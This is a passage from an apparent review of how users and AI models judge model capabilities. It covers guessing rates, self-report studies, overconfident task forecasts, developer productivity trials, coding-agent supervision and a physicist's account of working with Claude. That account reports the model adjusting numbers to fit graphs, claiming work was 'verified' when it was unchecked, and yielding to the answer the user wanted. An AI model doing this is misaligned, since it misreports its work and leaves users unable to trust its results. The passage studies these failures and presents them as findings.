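| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 79% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 87% |

Claude Fable 5.2 gave the most correct answers of any model on the test, but it also gave about six times as many wrong answers as Argon. A user who can easily check answers may prefer Fable, while one who can't may prefer Argon, which leaves half the questions without a full answer but is seldom wrong when it gives one. The test questions are hard, so all four models should make fewer errors on everyday facts.

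Models differ much more in guessing than in values, partly because the guessing test isolates one behaviour in one situation. The value axes average many behaviours over many kinds of task, so a model could have a strong habit in one situation and still sit near the middle of every axis. The guessing test also compares models from different companies, but this doesn't fully explain the larger gap, because guessing rates also vary within a company. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the earlier version of the test, OpenAI's guessing rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra.

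The same model's rate can vary with its effort setting, which affects how much it reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort, about the same as Argon's.

The figure also depends heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then changed it to 2% later that day. OpenAI said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis measured a rate of 51% for the same model, so a user can't compare one company's published rate with a rate from someone else's test. Astra did hallucinate less than GPT-5.6 Sol according to both sources, with OpenAI's revised figure for Sol at 9.4%.

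## Can a model say what it is like and where it will fail?

Researchers call a model's answer to a question like "Do you flatter people?" or "Can you do this job?" a self-report. A user can get a fluent self-report in seconds, whereas measuring how often a model guesses takes thousands of test questions. What models say about their traits is weak evidence of how they will behave in another conversation, and most models overestimate their chances of completing a task.

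### Personality questionnaires for models

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people how well a list of statements describes them. The best-known questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Researchers give these questionnaires to a language model by pasting in a statement such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious" and asking for a rating from 1 to 5. Because sampling can change the answer, they repeat each item many times and average the ratings into a score for each trait.

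*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared six models before and after post-training. Post-training made most of the trait scores more consistent between runs. It also made the traits correlate much as they do in people, so that higher conscientiousness came with higher self-control.

But an orderly profile can still be wrong. Self-reports predict behaviour only if the two vary together. For example, a model that rates itself as more cautious should also act more cautiously. Researchers measure the strength of this link with a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, the answers don't help predict the behaviour. A negative value means that higher ratings go with less of the behaviour.

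### Personas change the answers more than the behaviour

Han and colleagues gave 12 post-trained models tasks adapted from psychology. To measure flattery, they asked a model about a moral dilemma with no agreed answer, then asked again after first stating a user's opposing opinion, and recorded whether the model switched sides. To measure risk-taking, they had it choose how many of 32 cards to turn over in a game where good cards won points and bad ones lost them. Other tasks covered stereotyping and honesty about confidence. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, which is close to the 50% expected by chance.

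The researchers then assigned personas. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their flattery changed only weakly and inconsistently across three wordings of the persona. A self-controlled persona raised self-reported self-control but had no detectable effect on risk-taking. So if a user tells an assistant to be tough-minded and then asks whether it is, it will probably say yes, but that answer doesn't show that it will hold its ground in an argument.

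These models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and the largest Qwen model did follow the human pattern in 82% of cases. The test also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that traits and behaviour go together in models as they do in people. An agreeable person may give way in arguments, but a developer could train a model to be kind and still keep its answer when a user disagrees, so human trait words may not fit models.

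### Questions closer to what assistants do

Two studies from 2026 used questions that fit assistants better. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues rewrote questionnaire statements to describe the advice a model would give. They also built 2,262 scenarios from the same statements, each with two possible courses of action. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but hasn't checked her savings or her work schedule. Telling her to book counts as impulsive advice.

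The researchers tested 25 models and compared self-reports with advice only in scenarios that divided human judges, which excluded the Iceland trip because all ten judges preferred to wait. Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This is only weak evidence of a mismatch, because the middle of a rating scale need not correspond to 50% of recommendations, and how often a model picks the impulsive option also depends on how tempting the researchers made it. The ranking of the models is better evidence. Models that rated themselves higher on a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice.

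For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questionnaire items about assistants' habits, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary replies. The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the human ratings doesn't explain this low correlation, since accurate self-reports could still have reached between 0.55 and 0.78.

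The result for caution is the most informative because the human ratings were most reliable for that trait. Models' self-reported caution correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The correlation was highest for wordiness, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. Models' self-rated wordiness also poorly predicted how many words they wrote.

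### When self-reports do predict behaviour

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on *The Personality Illusion*, re-examined its result in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. They point out that even in people, Big Five traits predict particular behaviours poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20, while stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47. So they asked 11 models what they intended to do in a specific situation, such as whether they would turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. They then gave the models the task, either in the same conversation or in a new one.

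| Behaviour | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation (*r*) | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations (*r*) | Behaviour in one set-up and in the other (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Flattery | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the link averaged 0.40 for the first three behaviours, which is within the range for human intentions. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. In separate conversations, the link disappeared for flattery but mostly remained for honesty.

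The last column helps to explain why. When a model does the task in the same conversation, it can still see the questionnaire and its own answers. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tended to adopt it. Flattery depended so heavily on whether the questionnaire was visible that a model's behaviour in one set-up was no guide to its behaviour in the other, so a self-report had no stable behaviour to predict. Honesty about confidence varied less between set-ups. Stereotyping hardly changed, but models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias made more stereotyped associations.

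This explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies. Han and colleagues asked broad questions and measured behaviour in separate conversations, where even answers to narrow questions often fail to predict it. The favourable result comes from narrow questions, with the model's answers still in the conversation when its behaviour was measured. A user who asks an assistant how it should handle disagreement may therefore change how it does so for the rest of that chat, but learn little about how it will behave in the next one.

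The studies also made different comparisons. Kocielnik and colleagues tested each model under about 54 combinations of settings and prompts to see whether its behavior changed along with its self-description. Contreras compared models with one another. A model's self-description could change along with its behavior and still be wrong about whether the model is more cautious than others, which is what someone choosing an assistant wants to know. Even in Kocielnik and colleagues' test, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall link between self-description and behavior across separate conversations.

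### Does a model know itself better than it knows other models?

When a model describes itself correctly, it may be drawing only on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested for this on nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, using nine sets of behavioural tests. In one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when the user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates.

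The models' predictions of their own behaviour correlated with what they did at 0.04 when they were given only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they were shown the exact test questions. When asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the models gave answers that predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did, at 0.35. The best predictor was the other models' average behaviour, at 0.53.

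The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was more flattering answers. They estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to an objecting user on any subject. The largest models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour than the smaller ones, though the study could have missed a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict their behaviour in narrow cases, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

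A user without test results can therefore get a slightly better answer by asking the model how "a capable AI assistant" would handle the task, rather than how "you" would.

### Predicting success at a task

Ability might be easier for a model to judge than character, since a task has a result. A model's forecasts of its own success are well calibrated if tasks it gives a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if the tasks that succeed get higher forecasts than the ones that fail. A user can correct for poor calibration by lowering every forecast. Poor discrimination is worse, because lowering every forecast won't show which results to check.

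*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that newer ones have since replaced. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before trying it. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve.

In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline nine programming jobs in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that a model could do half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and began accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and roughly broke even. The models' choices made sense given their own forecasts of whether they would succeed, so errors in those forecasts cost them money.

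The third experiment used longer tasks, in which an agent had to fix faults in real software over many steps. Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although the researchers had expected the forecasts to improve. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail.

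Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar test on 100 harder programming tasks. A second copy of the same model reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average but had succeeded on 35% of the tasks. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

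If a correct result is worth 4 cents to a user and a wrong one costs 4 cents, unchecked work is worth accepting when it is right more than half the time. A user who believed the 73% figure would accept all 100 results from GPT-5.2 Codex, gaining 140 cents on the 35 correct ones and losing 260 cents on the 65 wrong ones.

Kaddour and colleagues corrected the calibration afterwards by rescaling the forecasts, which cut GPT-5.2 Codex's average gap between forecast and success rate from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling doesn't change which tasks get the higher forecasts. In a random pair of one success and one failure, GPT-5.2 Codex gave the success the higher forecast only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures for Claude and Gemini were 55% and 51%. For all three models, forecasts made before the work began were slightly better at separating successes from failures,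 perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raises the forecast even when it is wrong, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Forecasts made partway through a task moved in the opposite direction from those in the earlier study. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell slightly more on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed, so the drop didn't help identify which tasks would fail. The two studies used different models, tasks and methods. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work for its forecast, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy of the model to make one from the record so far.

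Asking the reviewer to look for bugs, rather than whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave out the missing information, and gave the fix a 25% chance. The fix failed. With GPT-5.2 Codex, however, looking for bugs lowered the forecasts for good and bad work by the same amount. It seemed to help the other two models tell good work from bad, though again the evidence is weak. A user probably gains more from the list of bugs than from the new percentage.

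### Newer models and training for better forecasts

Newer models also misjudge how long their work will take. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, to predict how long a task would take them. The agents mostly overestimated, whereas people tend to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. When the prompt told the agents how long to work, Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of only 1.2. Fable missed it by a factor of 2.9 and usually stopped early when asked for a long session.

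Training can improve a model's forecasts of its own success, at least if the model is small. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating a confidence that matched the outcome in text games and a simulated web shop. The agent's discrimination, or how well its confidence separated successes from failures, rose from near chance to between 68% and 85%. Most of the gain came from recognising, from the first step, which tasks were too hard for it. It was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. According to *Last Step Matters* (2026), early signs of uncertainty also don't predict failure in long research tasks. If these findings hold for larger models, trained forecasts would help users decide which tasks to hand over, but they would still have to check the results.

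### How people read a confident answer

Most users never ask a model for its confidence as a percentage and instead judge an answer by how it sounds. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), tested how well this works with 301 Americans. Participants read a question and a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all long since superseded.

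The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, which is the probability a model computed for its answer. This is separate from what the model says about itself, and users normally don't see it. Internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75 to 78% of the time. For the estimates of people who read the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was only 59 to 60%. So the models' internal confidence contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but their explanations didn't convey most of it. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were right far more often than they were.

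Part of the problem was the length of the explanations. Steyvers and colleagues had the models give a long explanation, a short one, or only the answer and a level of confidence. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A wordy assistant is therefore likely to seem more reliable than a terse one with the same accuracy.

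People trusted an answer least when it began with "I am not sure", more with "somewhat sure" and most with "sure". The researchers told the model which wording to use, so it did not always match the model's internal confidence. In the cases where the two matched, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

Even then, people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most people did not know enough to correct a wrong answer. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. An honest "I am not sure" is more useful to a user who can look the answer up.

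## How do users find out what a model is good and bad at?

A model's description of itself is a poor guide to what it can do, so users learn in other ways. They try the model on their own work, compare it with a rival, read reviews, take cues from how the company presents it, and assume that it works like software they already know. Using the model more corrects some of the mistaken beliefs they form, but fewer than one might expect, partly because users often don't find out which answers were wrong or how well they would have done without help.

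### Testing a model on one's own work

Developers publish benchmark scores, which show how well a model does on a standard set of test questions. Many users also judge models informally with their own prompts and criteria, which is called vibe-testing. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers and found that 82% had done this and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its scores suggested. Almost all the volunteers were technical people recruited through social media, and 92% used AI every day, so the general public may be quite different. The survey also can't show whether the scores or the users' impressions were wrong.

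The volunteers' most common methods were to try tasks from their own work and to compare two models' answers side by side. They mostly judged answers on correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with how they work (41%). Itzhak and colleagues also analysed 40 public comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They concluded that vibe-testers adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answer. One reviewer, for example, wanted a cooking-themed explanation of a concept for a non-technical audience, and valued an answer that felt clear and familiar.

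A test of this kind can easily be too small to show which assistant is better. Suppose one assistant would succeed at 80% of the tasks a user might bring and another at 70%, and she tries each on ten tasks. The better assistant scores higher only about 60% of the time, the two tie about 18% of the time, and the worse one scores higher about 22% of the time.

### Relying on other people's tests

Reviews save users this work, but a reviewer may ask for different things and value different answers than the user would. To test how much this matters, Itzhak and colleagues invented four users, from a beginner to an advanced developer, and described what each would ask for and care about. A language model then rewrote standard programming problems as each user might have put them. A beginner's version, for example, would suit someone still learning the programming language.

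Pairs of models answered the original and personalised versions. If only one model's program worked, that model won. If both programs worked or both failed, other language models judged which answer the imagined user would prefer. As a control, the researchers reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 beat two other OpenAI models, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B and the older GPT-4o, on one set of 100 problems.

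| Rival | Imagined user | Original problem | Personalised | Neutral rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3% | 77% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Advanced developer | 91% | 58% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | Beginner | 9% | 94% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | Advanced developer | 88% | 82% | 95% |

The original problems didn't indicate who was asking. GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, which suited the advanced developer, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like answers, which suited the beginner. Once the prompt described a beginner, GPT-5.1 usually won. So a user who tests a model without explaining what she needs sees its default style, and may reject a model that would otherwise have suited her.

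A serious weakness of the experiment is that GPT-5.1 wrote many of the personalised prompts and was one of the judges of its own answers. This can't explain the whole effect, because the results were mostly similar when another model rewrote the prompts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from winning 48% of the beginner's comparisons to 93% without GPT-5.1 as a judge. But the preferences may be peculiar to language models. Six graduate students checked a small sample of the judgements and agreed well with the judges on the original problems but not on the personalised ones, so it is unclear whether real beginners would have changed their minds in the same way. All of these models have since been replaced.

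### Assumptions from other software

People also bring expectations from search engines, databases and other programs. O'Brien and colleagues read a random sample of 500 Python conversations from a chat service that couldn't open web pages or run code. They agreed that in 50 of them the user might have had a mistaken belief about the service.

In 20 of the 50 conversations, the user seemed to think the assistant could look at a web page. In 14, the user asked for something that would require checking the program by running it, such as removing every error. In four, the user asked the assistant to run code, and in three, the user asked for something other than text, such as a weather chart for the port of Genoa. These counts are rough. When other members of the team labelled some of the conversations, their labels agreed only modestly, because a user who writes "remove all errors" may just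 think this makes a good prompt.

Many of the requests would make sense with other software. Some users asked for their full program back with one change. They may have assumed that the assistant stored a copy, as version-control software does, but it writes the whole program again and may change other parts by mistake. Others asked what was missing from their code without explaining what it should do. An automatic grader in a programming course could answer that question because it has the requirements. One user typed "clear this page", as if entering a command, and got instructions for a different program.

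The assistant's reply can strengthen such a belief. When a user asked for the value of "75% exponential", the assistant wrote a short program followed by its supposed output, 2.117. It could not run the program and had only predicted the output. But *e* to the power 0.75 is indeed about 2.117, so the user had good reason to think the program had run. One of the researchers also knew of a user whose assistant said a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later to ask how it was going.

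### How the product is presented

Companies and the media describe language models as machines, tools or companions. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether these descriptions change what people believe about the models (*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, 2026). In November 2024, they assigned 470 American adults without expertise in AI to watch a short video based on one of the three descriptions, or no video. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

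The average rating was 2.76 among people who had watched the companion video and 2.40 among everyone else. The video raised ratings for cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and for emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, but made no difference to bodily ones. The emotional rating was still near the bottom of the scale, so most of these viewers had not come to believe that models have feelings. People who had watched the companion video also trusted models' output less than those who had watched the tool video (4.31 against 4.77).

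Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025 and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight hard factual questions with help from a made-up assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One answer included the claims that people could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there was banned.

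The companion video again raised the mental capacities people attributed to models, but it didn't make them rely on Theta more. In all four groups, people gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time. The machine video seemed to make people more alert to contradictions. Its viewers agreed with 87% of Theta's consistent answers and 57% of its inconsistent ones, compared with 85% and 62% for all participants. The difference is modest, and real assistants contradict themselves less often than Theta did. Overall, the results suggest that people can attribute more of a mind to an assistant without becoming more likely to accept its answers.

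### Eighty rounds with the same assistant

First impressions would matter less if users corrected them with practice. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied practice in Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and decide whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. The researchers had 58 existing players judge 80 videos with advice from a simulated assistant that was right 75% of the time. Players saw the correct answer after each of their first 40 decisions.

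The researchers gave different players assistants with different weaknesses. One made as many mistakes on flowing vessels as on stalled ones. Another's mistakes were 90% missed stalls, and a third's were 90% reports of stalls that weren't there.

After all 80 videos, 72% of players said they didn't know or weren't sure what types of errors the assistant made. Even among players whose assistant made one type of error nine times as often as the other, only 9 of the 33 who answered the question picked the right type. Another 21 thought the errors were evenly divided, and 3 picked the wrong type.

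Players' opinion of the assistant also improved when they stopped seeing the correct answers. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated its performance at 2.45 after the first 40 videos, which came with answers, and 3.32 after the next 40, which didn't, although its accuracy was the same throughout. Users of a real assistant often don't see the correct answers either, so they may also overrate it.

The advice still helped. Players were right 66% of the time alone and 73% with the assistant in the final round. The most skilled players rejected about 80% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 36% for the least skilled. Skilled players could do this by looking at the vessel, without needing to know which errors the assistant tended to make. Because this depends on being good at the task, the people who need the most help are the least able to do it.

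### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Experts can also misjudge how much an assistant helps them. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. They completed 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task (quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Most used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

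Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). *AI coding tools and productivity* reports that they had expected AI to make them faster, and that afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. One likely reason they didn't notice the slowdown is that a developer who does a task with AI never sees how long the same task would have taken without it.

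METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI shortened tasks by an estimated 18% for developers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers avoided working without AI in the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

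These developers acted on a mental model of which tasks AI would speed up, and some evidence suggests it was useful. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speed-up of 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save a lot of time, compared with 6% overall. If the difference is real, developers may be better at judging where AI helps most than how much it helps. But METR's estimate for the new developers had a confidence interval 24 percentage points wide, so a difference of 6 points could easily be due to chance.

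### How experienced users supervise a coding agent

The way people supervise a model may also change with practice. Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code, its coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Until recently, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, although users could let it act without asking.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people used Claude Code, found that new users let it work without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

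Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it, so more freedom can lead to more interruptions. Experienced users may therefore have moved from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble, which would be a sensible use of a good mental model. The Decoder is more sceptical and considers the increase in interruptions small.

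The figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments, and there are other explanations for them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* suggests some users may have changed the default setting to suit their preferences as they got to know the product. People who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions.

Users who approve an agent's actions one by one aren't necessarily supervising it carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests were probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also takes the figure as a sign that approval can become a habit. The company has now made a more independent mode the default on most plans, so users who let the agent work without asking may never have chosen to.

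### A physicist's experience with Claude

In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, gives an unusually detailed account of learning a model's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic published the account, and it covers only one expert's experience. In December 2025, Schwartz spent two weeks guiding Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced, through a calculation about the debris from particle collisions. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself so that he could check each step.

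Within three days Claude had written a 20-page draft that looked professional. Schwartz then read it closely and found that Claude had adjusted numbers to make its graphs match instead of looking for the errors. In one graph it had dropped a source of uncertainty as too large, then smoothed the curve. In a later draft, the formula that the whole paper depended on was still wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system. Schwartz took hours to confirm the mistake, but Claude fixed it once he pointed out what was wrong.

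He came away with a list of Claude's strengths and weaknesses. Claude was good at algebra, writing code, combining results from different papers and revising repeatedly, and it produced 110 versions of the paper. But it wrote "verified" about things it hadn't checked, stopped looking once it had found one error, and went back to textbook conventions when the project used others. If he pressed it for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want.

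Schwartz used this list to decide how to work. He kept asking Claude to look for errors until it found no more, and had OpenAI's GPT check Claude's results. He compared Claude's ability to a second-year graduate student's, but the comparison didn't tell him how much to trust a finished draft. He wrote that no student would have given him a complete paper after three days and called it perfect. He advises students to learn what models do well and badly, and not to give up on them after one invented answer.

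*Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how Schwartz later changed the kind of work he gave Claude and let it look for problems that suited it. This approach led him to build BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Similar calculations come up in many sciences, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first the results were often correct but scientifically unremarkable. Schwartz had a good idea of what Claude could calculate, but he worked with experts in those fields to find questions worth answering. Some developers in METR's second trial also said that they chose different tasks when they had an agent, to make use of its strengths.

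## What do people infer from one success or one failure?

Schwartz advises students not to give up on a model after one invented answer. Whether that is good advice depends on how well one answer predicts the next. Users have to judge this for themselves because they see only a tiny part of what a model can do. Most single answers don't change what people expect on other questions. When they do, people tend to judge the model's successes and mistakes as they would a person's, which misleads them if different things are hard for the model than for people. It is less clear how much this affects the work they give it.

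### When users choose the questions

Developers usually compare models on a fixed set of questions. Users choose their own questions, and they mostly choose ones they expect the model to get right. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, proposed a way of scoring models that takes this into account. Let *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't. On a benchmark, each question has a fixed weight *p*(*x*), and the model's score is

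Σ *p*(*x*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

In everyday use the weights depend on what people decide to ask, and that depends on what they think of the model. Vafa and colleagues write these weights as *h*(*x* | *f*) and define human-deployed performance as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) · *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

In plain words, this is the share of right answers among the questions that people choose to give the model.

People decide which questions to give a model based on the answers they have already seen from it. The human generalization function, *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*), is a person's belief, between 0 and 1, that the model will answer question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to a different question, *x′*. The person might then give the model every question for which this belief exceeds a threshold such as 0.8.

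Vafa and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. One can do nothing else, while the other also answers every question about multivariable calculus but none about single-variable calculus, which students learn first. The calculus model is at least as good as the arithmetic model on every question, but a user may wrongly conclude that it can do all of mathematics.

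Suppose she has ten questions of each kind. She gives the arithmetic model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all ten correctly. She gives the calculus model all 30 questions, and it answers 20 (67%) correctly. The calculus model therefore has lower human-deployed performance, even though it is the better model.

Whether she is worse off depends on how much a mistake costs. In the game by Bansal and colleagues, a right answer earned 4 cents and a wrong one lost 16. Under those rules, she would earn 40 cents with the arithmetic model. With the calculus model, she would earn 80 cents and lose 160, for a net loss of 80 cents. If a mistake cost only 4 cents, she would end with 40 cents with either model, and if mistakes cost nothing, she would earn more with the calculus model.

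Vafa and colleagues prove that such a reversal is always possible when one model gets right everything that another does, and neither is always right or always wrong. Some way of choosing questions will then give the better model the lower score. The proof doesn't show that people choose questions that way, so the researchers also ran a survey.

### Most answers change nobody's mind

Each respondent in the survey judged 15 pairs of questions. For each pair, respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, then saw how a model had answered the other and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, on subjects from law and literature to logic puzzles.

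In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small, old language model, to predict which pairs would, and used more of those pairs in each new stage of the survey. As a result, changes of mind are much more common in the final 18,972 judgements than they would be for randomly paired questions.

BERT could predict these changes fairly well. Given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it identified the pair that did 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a rule based only on whether the model's answer was correct. For example, it predicted that a wrong answer about chemistry would affect beliefs about a question on metabolism, and that a right answer about a television sitcom wouldn't affect beliefs about arithmetic.

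People changed their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance of a changed belief after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high, since BERT was trained on a sample with unusually many changes, but the survey answers showed the same pattern.

People are often right to ignore one answer when predicting another, since a model's knowledge of sitcoms is little evidence of its ability at arithmetic. But even cautious inferences can be wrong. In one case, Meta's Llama-2 70B correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps. Respondents then became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle with different starting positions, but it got that one wrong.

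### When mistakes are expensive

Vafa and colleagues next tested whether people's beliefs fit some models better than others. For each question, let *y* be 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and let *b* be the belief that it would be right. The score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

The score gives credit for confidence in a right answer and for doubt about a wrong one. The weight on doubt is α, which corresponds to a user who gives the model a question only if her belief that it will answer correctly is at least α / (1 + α). That threshold is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99. The researchers divided each total by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. The table shows four of the eight models they tested.

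| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, scored best at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Alpaca, a small model, did the reverse. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads people to hand over questions the model will get wrong.

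This reversal is fairly weak evidence. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think, and nobody in the survey had used the models being scored. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and come from only 500 pairs of questions. GPT-4 still scored best at the 90% threshold. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

The result suggests that a more capable model's mistakes are not necessarily easier to anticipate, but it doesn't show that cautious users should prefer weaker models. With α = 99, the score is almost exactly people's average doubt that a model would correctly answer the questions it got wrong. GPT-4's 0.379 therefore means that people gave it, on average, about a 62% chance of getting those questions right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. Because the researchers divided by the highest possible total, GPT-4 got no credit at this threshold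 for making fewer mistakes, so a user could be slightly worse at anticipating its mistakes and still lose less money with it.

### Judging a model as one would judge a person

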